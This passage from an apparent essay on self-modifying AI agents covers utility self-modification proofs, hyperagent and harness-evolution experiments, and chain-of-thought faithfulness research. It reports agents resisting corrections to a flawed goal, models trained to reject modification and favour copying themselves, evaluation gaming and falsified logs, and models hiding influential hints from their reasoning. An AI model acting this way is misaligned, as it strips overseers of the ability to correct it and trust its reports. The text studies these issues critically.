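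That is probably unavoidable, but it does not make the two methods equally good, because the beings' predictions keep failing. A goal cannot turn out to be false the way a prediction can. An agent whose only goal is to deliver parcels on time has no other goal by which to judge that one.

### Three ways to score a change of goal

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that can replace their own criterion, represented as a utility function that scores each step between 0 and 1. In one example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and gets its score from winning. It discovers a bug that lets it change its utility function to one that always returns 1 by sending a command instead of a move.

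Whether the agent sends the command depends on its value function, the rule it uses to add up the scores it expects from each option. Everitt and colleagues compare three value functions.

- A hedonistic agent scores the future by the criterion it will have then.
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present criterion and assumes that it will go on behaving as it does now.
- A realistic agent scores the future by its present criterion and predicts how the change will affect its behaviour.

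Suppose a courier agent's daily score is the share of parcels that it delivers on time, currently 90 in 100. It could adopt the criterion "always score 1". It would then have no reason to prefer a fast route to a slow one, and on-time deliveries would fall to 10 in 100. Like the agents in the paper, it gives later scores less weight. If each day counts for 0.9 times as much as the day before, a constant daily score of s is worth

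s + 0.9s + 0.81s + … = 10s.

| Value function | Keep the present criterion | Adopt "always score 1" | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 × 0.9 = 9 | 10 × 1 = 10 | Adopts it |
| Ignorant | 10 × 0.9 = 9 | 10 × 0.9 = 9 | Might do either |
| Realistic | 10 × 0.9 = 9 | 10 × 0.1 = 1 | Keeps its criterion |

Better predictions wouldn't help the hedonistic agent. It could foresee every late parcel and still adopt the new criterion, because late parcels would also score 1. The ignorant agent doesn't want to deceive itself, but it sees no difference between the two options, so it might ruin itself by accident.

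The realistic agent is the only one that reliably keeps its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that if it starts by choosing perfectly, every later version will also choose perfectly by the original criterion. If a successor would act badly after some observation that has any chance of occurring, building that successor has a lower expected score than keeping the present design, so the agent won't build it. The same applies to each successor in turn.

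The proof assumes that neither the criterion nor the world rewards or punishes self-modification as such. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) had already shown that an agent won't modify its utility function if it makes only changes that strictly increase its expected score. The later proof holds without this restriction. It also covers an agent that picks arbitrarily among equally good options, because any change the agent makes will be harmless by its original criterion.

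Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by the original criterion. The theorem also does not rule out falsified records. If the courier agent's score depends on the delivery times in the log, the agent may keep its criterion, "parcels recorded as on time", and set the clocks back.

### How a small mistake can grow

Real agents don't choose perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examine what happens when a realistic agent may fall short of the best available choice by up to a small amount, ε. They find that its performance can get exponentially worse over time. After the agent has had t − 1 days on which to rewrite itself, it may be losing as much as

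ε/γ^(t−1),

where γ is the factor by which each day counts for less than the day before. The loss can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), the most that the agent could ever score.

In the courier example γ is 0.9, so a perfect record is worth 10. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the agent considers a rewrite that would work perfectly for 44 days and then never deliver another parcel on time. Judged from the first day, the rewrite loses only

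0.9⁴⁴ × 10 ≈ 0.097.

That is within the margin of error, so the agent might accept the rewrite, but on day 45 it loses the whole 10. An agent with the same margin that couldn't rewrite itself would choose again on day 45 and lose at most 0.1 from then on. Shortsighted agents deteriorate faster. If γ were 0.5, the agent could accept a rewrite that ruined everything from day 6 on.

Other kinds of error don't grow this way. Suppose the agent chooses perfectly but its criterion is wrong by up to 0.01 a day. It may lose up to 0.2 in total compared with using the correct criterion, but that limit is the same on day 45 as on day 1. It still won't build a successor that seems worse by its own nearly correct criterion. The same holds for an agent with slightly wrong beliefs about the world.

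These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent will decline like this. They also assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time and that no human corrects it. But their result shows that the agent must both keep the right criterion and apply it well when it judges a rewrite. It could try to allow for its own mistakes, but in their model any deliberation about those mistakes is subject to the same error.

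Another problem is that agents usually judge changes by tests, which measure the criterion only partly. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that a series of updates can raise a program's test score every time while its true performance falls. For example, a route planner might solve 60 of 100 problems within a test's one-second limit and all 100 given unlimited time. An update could let it solve one more problem within the limit but make it run forever on five of the slow ones. After five such updates, it would solve 65 problems within the limit but only 75 given unlimited time. A test with a longer limit would reveal the loss.

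Evidence can also become less reliable as an agent reuses it. If an agent tries 20 changes on the same 50 trips, the change that scores best may do so only because it suits the peculiarities of those trips. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) describes choosing changes to oneself by their measured results as an extra layer of selection, which can fit chance patterns in the data just as ordinary learning can.

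### Does every change need something unchanged?

If an agent can change its rules, its tests and its criterion, something else may have to stay the same. In *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, Perrier (2026) argues that the part of a system that makes a change must itself stay unchanged, at least while the change is taking place. He calls this part a supplement, a term from the philosopher Jacques Derrida. In his view, a system that can also modify the tests it uses to tell its own features apart can't secure its identity over time, and whether it is still the same system depends on which features someone decides to hold fixed.

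The claim about supplements resembles Koch's local evaluative closure, and seems right in this plain form. When the courier program's second auditor changes the correction factor, the code that makes the change has to keep working until it has finished. But that doesn't mean any part must stay the same permanently. Two auditors could rewrite each other on alternate nights, and after two nights none of their original code might remain.

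Perrier supports his argument with algebra. He represents the states of a system as vectors and uses three operators that act on them. U updates the system, D distinguishes its features, and R produces its description of itself. The commutator of U and D is

[U, D] = UD − DU,

where UD means applying D first and then U. If the order makes no difference, the commutator is zero and the operators are said to commute. Perrier defines a supplement for U as any operator that commutes with U.

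His main theorem is that if a self-description R is built by adding and multiplying D and operators that commute with U, then [U, R] is a sum of terms of the form A[U, D]B, where A and B are other operators. So if updating the system disturbs its tests, it also disturbs a self-description built from those tests, unless the terms cancel or the factors A and B make them zero.

For example, suppose a program can be in only two states, one with a standard of 5 minutes and one with a standard of 10, and U swaps them. D leaves the 5-minute state alone and multiplies the 10-minute state by −1, so the sign shows which standard is in force. If we start with the 5-minute state and apply D and then U, we get the 10-minute state with a plus sign. If we apply U and then D, we get it with a minus sign, so the operators don't commute.

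This program can also illustrate the exception. Let the self-description be D², which applies D twice. The two signs cancel, so D² leaves both states alone and commutes with U. In the theorem's terms,

[U, D²] = [U, D]D + D[U, D] = 0,

even though [U, D] isn't zero. Perrier allows for such cases but considers them exceptional. A description that ignores which standard is in force isn't very informative, so this exception alone does little damage to his argument.

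Perrier's definition of a supplement causes more trouble, because an operator can commute with a change without being the unmodified part that makes the change. The swap changes the only thing the program stores, yet it has a supplement under this definition. The operator that replaces either state with an equal mixture of the two commutes with the swap, because swapping the states leaves an equal mixture as it was. But this operator isn't part of the program, and it doesn't carry out the swap. Every operator also commutes with itself, so the definition makes every update its own supplement.

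For questions of identity, Perrier uses a narrower kind of supplement, which must identify a feature that makes the system what it is. Someone must choose that feature before the algebra can begin. The theorem is correct and works much like the product rule in calculus, but it doesn't prove that modification needs an unmodified part. That claim depends on the plain argument.

Perrier also compares these systems to the liar sentence ("This sentence is false"). In his account, the liar paradox arises because a commutator is zero, but the difficulty in a self-modifying system arises because a different commutator isn't zero, so it is hard to see why the two should be the same phenomenon. A program that describes itself differently after a change hasn't contradicted itself, and an accurate description often should change when the program does.

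### What language models do when they reconsider

Large language models don't have a single utility function that anyone can read, so it is less clear what they would keep if they examined themselves. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) describes how better planning might lead a model to abandon a goal its developers gave it.

Suppose a courier agent has a stack of plans. At the top is the aim of serving customers, then the policy of following the dispatcher's instructions, then the plan to use the ring road, and finally the next turn. If the ring road is blocked, the agent should reconsider that plan. Lucassen and colleagues suggest that an ideal planner would reconsider any level at which a fresh decision, using everything it now knows, would change what it does next. But if a fresh decision would also lead the agent to drop the dispatcher's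 instructions, the same skill that gets it off a blocked road would make it disobedient, since it had obeyed only because it hadn't thought about whether to.

This would require a model to step back at the right moments and to have high-level preferences that it would change on reflection. Lucassen and colleagues tested for both, mainly on two old OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. In one experiment, the models had to start solving quadratic equations by factoring, although only the quadratic formula would work. The researchers asked at different points whether the model should change its approach. GPT-4 became more likely to say yes shortly before it changed its approach, but GPT-3.5-turbo did not.

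In another experiment, the models chose between pairs of cards from the game Dominion. Sometimes their choices formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Someone with such preferences might pay a little for each exchange and end up with the card she started with. GPT-4 had fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers pointed out a cycle, GPT-4 always chose to remove it, while GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept it.

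Lucassen and colleagues call these results very preliminary. In a third experiment, on choosing among three levers with uncertain payouts, all the models did poorly and there was no clear trend. Answers to the question about changing approach also varied considerably with its wording. Making preferences about cards consistent is very different from giving up a goal, and a model that removes contradictions might even hold its remaining goals more firmly.

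A more recent experiment comes closer to a change of criterion. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tested it in conversations, and then either adopted it or declared itself finished. In one variant of the task, Stroganov told the model to create a better version of itself, and the model had to decide what "better" meant.

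The models differed mainly in whether they stopped. Over 54 runs, nine per model, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always declared that they had finished, while GPT-4o did so in only 11% of its runs. Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run by hand, and after 101 rounds the model was still adding material. Grok-4 tended to stop when it could choose its own aim or had to make itself happier, but not when it had to improve itself.

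Honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing in the prompts of all six models, even after more than 100 changes. Stroganov warns that this measures what the prompts contain, not how the models behave. The experiment also didn't change the trained models themselves. Each model wrote and judged its own new prompts, so its standards may have stayed the same while its instructions changed. In a follow-up, Stroganov had five of the models compare answers produced under an old prompt and its replacement. Each model judged the answers once with the old prompt and once with no prompt, and both sets of verdicts favored the same prompt's answers overall. We would expect this if most of the standard came from training.

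Training can also affect whether a model prefers to stay as it is. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained models on different descriptions of themselves and then asked them to choose between hypothetical options. Some of the resulting models were more likely than the originals to reject modifications to themselves and to approve of copying themselves. The study didn't test whether the models would act on these choices.

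Anthropic trains its Claude models with *Claude's Constitution*, a document about the values it wants them to have. The document states that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". According to an online summary with the same title, Claude Mythos Preview endorsed the document in all 25 of its responses, and each time it pointed out the circularity of asking a model to evaluate a document it was trained on. Two other Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, explicitly endorsed it in only 48% and 16% of their responses. Training on a document evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will endorse it. But the endorsements are only weak evidence that the document is good, because a model trained on a worse one might have endorsed that too.

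### Bad standards that last

The proof that a realistic agent keeps its goal doesn't depend on what the goal is. Suppose the courier company discovers that its agent makes the vans speed to be on time. The company wants a new criterion that also counts accidents, which would lower on-time deliveries from 90 in 100 to 85. The change would reduce the expected total from 9 to 8.5 by the agent's present criterion, so the agent would resist it for the same reason that it refused to adopt "always score 1".

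Everitt and colleagues recognise this problem and add that designers can't easily solve it by having the agent learn its criterion gradually from people. If learning replaces one utility function with another, a realistic agent will prefer to stop learning, because its later criteria might lead it to act against its present one.

A realistic agent that already had the criterion "always score 1" would give every possible future the same score, so it would accept any design, including its own. The company could change the criterion back without resistance. A hedonistic agent would resist, since its score would fall from 1 to 0.9 a day. So whether a bad criterion lasts depends partly on how the agent scores changes to it.

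People seem to escape bad standards more easily because they have several at once. Someone who judges her work only by how much she gets done may notice that she is exhausted and that her friends avoid her. Because she cares about both, she can revise one standard by appealing to the others, as Yudkowsky recommends. An agent could have several criteria too, but it would need a way to settle conflicts between them. If it added them up, the total would be a single criterion again, and a realistic agent would protect the weights in the sum just as it protected on-time deliveries.

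## Programs that edit their own improvement procedure

A Gödel machine changes its code only after proving that the change is worth making, but such proofs have so far been impractical. Most programs that rewrite themselves today rely on tests instead. A large language model proposes new code, the new version attempts a set of tasks, and its score helps determine whether later versions build on it.

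A test takes far less work than a proof, but it establishes less. If a rewritten route chooser delivers 45 of 50 parcels on time and the old one delivered 40, the courier company knows how the new version did on one day's parcels. A Gödel machine's proof would also have covered whatever the new version did later, including its own rewrites. A program that relies on tests has to test again after every change, but it avoids the Löbian obstacle because it never has to prove that its successor's reasoning is sound.

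### Three earlier designs

In 2023 Eric Zelikman and colleagues applied self-improvement to code generation with STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer. STOP used an optimizer, a program that improves other programs, to improve the optimizer's own code. The language model that wrote the code stayed the same.

The design that Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Gödel Agent* can change more. It has a policy π, which solves the tasks, and a learning algorithm I, which changes the policy. Both can change at every step:

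πₜ₊₁, Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ(πₜ, Iₜ, rₜ, g), with rₜ = U(E, πₜ),

where g is the goal, E the environment and U the function that scores the policy. The agent reads its own code from the computer's memory while it runs and overwrites parts of it. In Koch's terms, it can modify both its functional rules and its modification mechanism.

Yin and colleagues write that the agent can improve itself "without any limitation", but in their formula the goal g and the scoring function U do not change over time. People supply both, as well as the language model. Using GPT-3.5, the agent solved 64.2% of the problems on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 53.4% for the best rival, whose learning algorithm was fixed. On three other benchmarks, it led that rival by 1.5 points or less.

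The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps an archive of coding agents that edit their own code. Improving a coding agent is itself a coding task, so an agent that gets better at fixing programs should also get better at improving itself. But the agent couldn't change how its improvements were planned. The researchers used a fixed prompt to have a language model read the agent's code and the log of a task, then write one detailed plan for improvement, which the agent carried out.

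The design also depends on the tasks being coding tasks, because an agent that gets better at writing poetry doesn't thereby get better at editing its own code.

### Merging the two agents

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to remove both restrictions. They call the part of a program that solves tasks the task agent, and the part that proposes changes the meta agent. A fixed meta agent limits what the program can become. They argue that adding another system to improve the meta agent only moves the problem up a level and leads to "an infinite regress of meta-levels".

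Their solution, called a hyperagent, puts the task agent and the meta agent in a single editable program. The meta agent can then edit both the code that solves tasks and its own code. The first hyperagent is deliberately simple. Its task agent asks a language model one question and returns the answer. Its meta agent has tools for running commands and editing files, and an instruction to modify any part of the code. It can also look up the scores of earlier versions and see how many rounds are left.

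The search works as follows.

1. The archive starts with the first hyperagent and its score.
2. A fixed rule selects parents from the archive, partly at random.
3. Each parent's meta agent produces a modified version of the whole program, which may include a new meta agent.
4. The child attempts a small sample of the tasks. If it does well enough, it attempts the rest.
5. If the child's code compiles, it joins the archive with its score, even if that score is low.
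6. The next round starts again at step 2.

Low-scoring versions stay in the archive because a later improvement may build on them. The selection rule gives each version the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − m))) × 1/(1 + n),

where a is its score, m is the mean of the three highest scores in the archive, and n is the number of working children it already has. Suppose m is 0.6. A version that scores 0.6 and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.10. A version that scores only 0.4 but has no children gets 0.12, so the rule picks it slightly more often.

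### What five runs per method showed

Zhang and colleagues ran the system, DGM-Hyperagents, for 100 rounds on two kinds of task at once. In paper review, the program reads an AI research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robotics, it writes a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements so that the robot can learn from the scores. During the search, the robot had to walk forward. In the final test, the program had to write a new function to get the robot to raise its torso as high as possible.

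They compared the system with four others. One kept the first meta agent throughout, so only the initial editing procedure made changes. Another had no archive, and each new version replaced the last. The third was the original Darwin Gödel Machine, and the fourth was the same machine with its planning prompt rewritten by hand for the new tasks. They ran each method five times. The table gives median scores on test tasks the programs had not seen, with 95% intervals in brackets.

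| Method | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| First hyperagent, before any changes | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM-Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with a customised prompt | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

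The gap between 0.710 and 0.0 on paper review is a misleading measure of how much better the final program judges papers. The first hyperagent scored 0.0 because its answers were not in the required format, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this score doesn't measure the language model's ability to judge papers. The fixed meta agent's median of 0.0 probably has the same cause. It is still a failure of the improvement procedure, because 100 rounds of editing usually didn't fix the format. It is better to compare 0.710 with the score of about 0.5 that a program would get by tossing a coin, since there are only two possible answers, and with the 0.630 of a reviewing program that other researchers had designed by hand.

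The robotics result is stronger evidence that editing the meta agent helps. The first hyperagent occasionally produced a working reward function and scored 0.060. The score rose to 0.213 with a fixed meta agent and to 0.372 with an editable one. The intervals for the fixed and editable versions don't overlap, though five runs is a small sample. The reward functions from DGM-Hyperagents almost always made the robot jump, while those from the customised Darwin Gödel Machine often left it standing tall, which raises the torso less.

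However, the advantage over that customised machine was not statistically significant on either task. The system saved researchers the work of writing a new prompt for each kind of task, but the runs don't establish that it did that work better than they had.

On coding, the domain the original Darwin Gödel Machine was built for, DGM-Hyperagents improved about as much as the original had. Its score on the full benchmark rose from 0.084 to 0.267, compared with a rise from 0.142 to 0.307 for the original.

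### Whether the skill of improving carries over

A higher score could come from a better task agent, a better meta agent or both. To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues tested hyperagents from the earlier runs on a new kind of task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the meta agent and had it produce new task agents for 50 rounds. The measure, imp@50, is the test score of the best agent the meta agent produced minus the score of the agent it started with. Because the meta agent could not change during the test, any gain had to come from skills it already had.

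| What they transferred | imp@50 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
| The task agent only | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) |
| The meta agent only | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) |
| Both | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

The transferred meta agent accounts for nearly all of the gain. Agents from the customised Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing in the same test, so whatever that machine had learned about reviewing papers and training robots didn't make it better at producing agents for a new task.

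Formatting affects this test too, because the first task agent again scored 0.0 for answers in the wrong form. Formatting can't explain everything, since random guesses among the four possible grades would be right about a quarter of the time. But part of what the meta agent carried over may simply be checking the required answer format.

The advantage also shrank over time. After 200 rounds in which every hyperagent could keep editing its meta agent, those that started from the earlier runs reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The earlier experience gave a head start, but there is no clear sign that improvement sped up. Zhang and colleagues report that progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds and don't claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

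### The records it kept of its own changes

The first hyperagent had access to old scores but no system for using them. During the runs, the meta agents wrote one called PerformanceTracker, which stores each version's score with the version number, the kind of task and the time. It also computes a trend by subtracting the average of five earlier scores from the average of the latest five, so a positive number means the versions are getting better.

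Other code stores notes in a file that later versions read before making changes. In one run, the notes on paper review included these results.

| Version | Accuracy | Papers accepted | The program's own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 63% | 25% | Most accurate, but too harsh |
| 64 | 61% | 53% | Best balance |
| 66 | 52% | 94% | Over-corrected |

The meta agent attributed the fall at version 66 to changes made in version 65. According to its notes, words such as "fair" and "recognize" in the prompt had made the reviewer too lenient. It then wrote a new prompt that listed explicit grounds for rejection and told the reviewer to reject borderline papers unless their contribution was clearly valuable.

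This program audits itself at two levels. Judging papers is level 0, and changing the prompt after looking at those judgments is level 1. Examining how its earlier changes to the prompt turned out is level 2, like the work of the courier company's second auditor. That auditor only counts failed corrections, whereas these notes include a guess about why a correction failed. The guess may be wrong. A better score for the next version would support the new prompt, but it wouldn't show that those two words had caused the trouble.

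The program also learned to look for lopsided answers. In one case, it found that it was accepting 99% of papers and was right only 49% of the time. After a correction, its accuracy rose to 63%.

The meta agent can edit any of its code, so it could delete these records or stop consulting them. The researchers kept separate logs of every prompt, tool call and code change.

### What people kept fixed

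A hyperagent can change its prompts, tools, memory, error handling and the way it uses the language model. It can't change the model's weights, the tasks, the evaluation, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the rule for selecting parents. Each round also has a time limit. Zhang and colleagues fixed these parts for safety, to prevent the program from gaming its evaluation, and to keep the runs comparable. They accept that every real system has some fixed boundary, such as its hardware and its objective, and claim only to have moved that boundary outward.

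Merging the agents removed the question of what edits the editor. Kleene's theorem already implies that a program can work on its own code without a stack of further programs, and a hyperagent does this in practice. The regress of trust, however, stops at the evaluation because people decided it would. A child counts as an improvement if the evaluation gives it a higher score, and nothing in the system checks whether the evaluation is right.

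If the courier company used such a system and scored each version by its mean error, the search could rewrite both auditors completely and still favour a program whose morning and midday errors cancelled out. Its editing procedure might become very good at finding such programs. This is an example of Koch's local evaluative closure, with the criterion fixed for the whole run. The fixed criterion is also an example of the unmodified remainder that Perrier says every modification needs.

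This arrangement is typical. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, survey 1,250 papers and find that nearly all of them study systems that improve against a fixed external standard. They also mention the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a design that goes further by letting the evaluators change along with the agents.

In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues made one of their fixed parts, the selection rule, editable. The rule started as a random choice, and the newest hyperagent in the archive could replace it. In every run, the hyperagents soon wrote variants of a well-known formula that adds a bonus for versions with few children, so that the search doesn't keep returning to the same versions. Some also increased the bonus by 40% when the scores stopped varying much.

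| Rule for selecting parents | Average test score on the two kinds of task |
|---|---|
| Random throughout | 0.428 (0.407–0.432) |
| Editable, starting from random | 0.491 (0.387–0.512) |
| Written by the researchers | 0.532 (0.384–0.586) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The editable rule seems to have done better than random selection but not better than the researchers' rule. The hyperagents' versions were complicated and sensitive to their settings.

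Progress on the selection rule may also be slow, because a hyperagent's score measures how well it reviews papers and writes reward functions, while the quality of the rule affects only the scores of later versions descended from the parents it picks. The newest hyperagent also chooses the parents even if its own score is poor. Making the rule editable therefore did not provide a good way to test it.

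### Would more attempts do as well?

A program that rewrites itself 100 times gets 100 chances to score well, and its later versions may use more computing time on each task. The score might rise for these reasons even if the rewriting added nothing.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested this on systems similar to hyperagents. A harness is everything around a language model that turns it into an agent, such as its prompts, tools, memory and control code. In harness evolution, a meta agent repeatedly rewrites the harness while the model's weights stay the same. Wang and colleagues gave harness evolution and several simpler methods five attempts each per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands.

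Parallel sampling makes five separate attempts and picks one. Sequential refinement reviews each attempt before making the next. Neither changes the harness. Harness evolution rewrites one harness for all the tasks, and a variant, harness scaling, rewrites it separately for each task. The table gives averages over three models. In the first column, the agents had to judge their own work. In the second, they could see whether each attempt had passed the benchmark's tests, and a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

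| Method | Solved without test results (%) | Solved with test results (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original harness | 68.2 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Harness evolution scored lowest in both columns among the methods with five attempts. Without test results, it did slightly worse on average than a single attempt with the original harness, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. An agent that revises its own procedure based on its own judgment can evidently make itself worse.

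Wang and colleagues also checked whether an evolved harness helped with new tasks. They evolved it on 45 tasks, selected the best version on another 10 and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after evolution.

The results were different for long games, in which an agent has to work out unfamiliar rules and gets detailed feedback as it plays. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could rewrite its harness during the game. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote useful tools, including one that compared successive frames. The gains were smaller on a second set of games, about 11% on average. These harnesses only had to suit the game in progress, so the results don't show that the agents found generally better designs.

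Wang and colleagues suggest that a good harness can add little on Terminal-Bench, because a command line and a short prompt are enough for most of the tasks that the models can solve at all. Rewriting the harness seems more likely to help when the original lacks something the task requires and the feedback shows what is missing.

### Where the gains come from

Some gains come from tailoring the program to one benchmark. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, describe a harness that evolved on simulated household tasks, such as finding a mug and putting it on a shelf. It grew from 66 lines of code to 503 and solved every task in the set used for the search. It never called the language model, relying instead on a table of where 47 kinds of object are usually found and fixed rules for each type of instruction.

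To measure this, Ding and colleagues divide the gain in score into three parts:

gain = O + T + G.

O is how much the evolved harness's score drops when the tricks found in it are disabled. T is how much the original harness's score rises when it gets as much computing as the evolved one uses. G is the rest of the total gain. In one case, the total gain on a mathematics benchmark was 20 points. About 11 came from tricks and 6 from extra computing, leaving 3 that might reflect a better harness.

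Of the 25 combinations of method, model and benchmark examined, 21 showed a statistically significant gain. On average across those 21, tricks accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computing for 14%. The remainder is only an upper limit on real improvement, since some tricks may have gone unnoticed. In two cases on a software benchmark, neither tricks nor extra computing explained any of the gain, yet the evolved harness did worse than the original on new tasks.

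The search for tricks is itself an audit. An AI agent examines the evolved code, and a person reviews the agent's proposals for matching the computing budget and disabling the tricks. The method for checking self-improving programs therefore relies on another auditor. That auditor can miss tricks too, which is one reason the estimate for tricks is a minimum.

Neither study tested hyperagents, and the hyperagent experiments already answer some of these doubts. The version with a fixed meta agent also had 100 rounds, so the number of attempts doesn't explain the difference in robotics. The final tests used new tasks, and the transfer test used a new kind of task. But Zhang and colleagues counted rounds rather than computing time, and a hyperagent can call the language model any number of times within a round's time limit. Some of its advantage could therefore come from heavier use of the model,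 and ruling that out would require a comparison with equal computing.

### Automated researchers and a fixed list of failures

Tests work best when people already know what they want to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) applies this idea to AI safety. Alignment failures are behaviours that a model's developers didn't intend, such as deceiving users, flattering them, or giving in to prompts designed to defeat its safeguards, and public benchmarks already exist for many of them.

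The automated researchers in the study are AI agents that propose methods and data to further train another model. Their task is to improve its scores on several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving its general abilities. Unlike a hyperagent, they change a model's weights, but these are the other model's weights rather than their own.

Chen and colleagues report that the best methods significantly reduced the target failure in all ten cases they studied. The improvement also appeared on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits of longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large as the original. These results make it less likely that the agents had merely found tricks for particular tests, as the household program did.

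Starting the agents with ideas from human researchers did not improve the results. Chen and colleagues suggest that current systems may not need guidance from experienced researchers on problems of this kind. Their suggestion applies to finding a treatment for a failure that somebody has already identified and measured. People chose the ten failures, and existing benchmarks defined what counted as reducing them.

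## Whether an agent's account of its own reasoning is accurate

The hyperagent concluded that two words in its prompt had made it too lenient, and it used that explanation to write its next prompt. If the explanation was wrong, the agent may have changed something that was working. An audit is only as reliable as the record it examines, and an agent's reasons are harder to record than its results.

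Suppose the courier company replaces its route chooser with a large language model. At 8:05 the model sends a van along the ring road, and the van arrives 20 minutes late. An auditor who wants to know why the model chose that route could look at three kinds of record.

| Record | In this case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A log of inputs and outputs | The traffic data at 8:05, the choice of the ring road and the arrival time | It contains no reasons |
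| A chain of thought, the text that a model writes before it answers | "The main road is busy, so the ring road is faster" | It can leave out what actually decided the matter |
| A report made afterwards | The model's reply when the dispatcher asks about the trip that evening | The model can make up a plausible reason from the log |

The log is the easiest to trust. If the program is deterministic, a replay also recovers every calculation between the logged steps, but for a language model those are billions of multiplications that nobody can read as reasons. A chain of thought is readable, and the model processes its own text as it continues, so the text can help cause the answer. Factors that the text doesn't mention can also help cause it. A report made after the decision cannot have influenced it.

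In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people, too, often misstate the causes of their own choices. A shopper might take a jacket because it was nearest the door, yet sincerely explain that she liked the colour. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, summarise the account as saying that people can notice that something unusual has happened in their thinking, but then make up what it was.

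### Hints that change the answer

To check whether a model's explanation of its answer is accurate, researchers need to know what actually caused the answer, and the simplest way is to introduce a cause themselves. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

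Researchers at Anthropic ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out such a hint tended to be longer than the others, so a long explanation isn't necessarily complete. Models trained to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

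Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. Each answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints influenced the answer in 10,276 of them. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of those cases, depending on the model. A model's training and family predicted this rate better than its size did.

The rates also varied with the kind of hint, and were lowest for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and to the user's opinion (53.9%). An auditor would especially want to know about the user's opinion, because a dispatcher who asks "wouldn't the ring road be better?" gives a hint of this kind.

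These percentages depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgments of the hints in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young takes this to suggest that models recognise the influence and suppress it. A keyword search can't establish this, since a model may mention a hint without treating it as a reason, and a short answer leaves out most of the thinking. But an auditor who reads only the answers will miss most of the acknowledgments.

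Planted hints are artificial, so these results might not carry over to ordinary questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions between a model's answers instead. Suppose a model answers yes when asked whether route A is longer than route B, and yes again when asked whether B is longer than A, with a sensible-looking argument each time. The arguments probably didn't produce the answers, since a bias towards "yes" would explain both. The study found unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks without hints. Models that think at length before answering were more faithful, but not entirely.

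OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor through its chain of thought than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Auditors therefore also need methods that don't depend on reading the chain of thought.

### Concepts that researchers plant inside a model

A model can reread a hint that is in its prompt. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first released in 2025) tested whether Anthropic's models could notice something that was nowhere in the text. The method has four steps.

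1. Record the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, just before it answers "Tell me about bread."
2. Subtract its average activations for other words. The pattern that remains represents bread.
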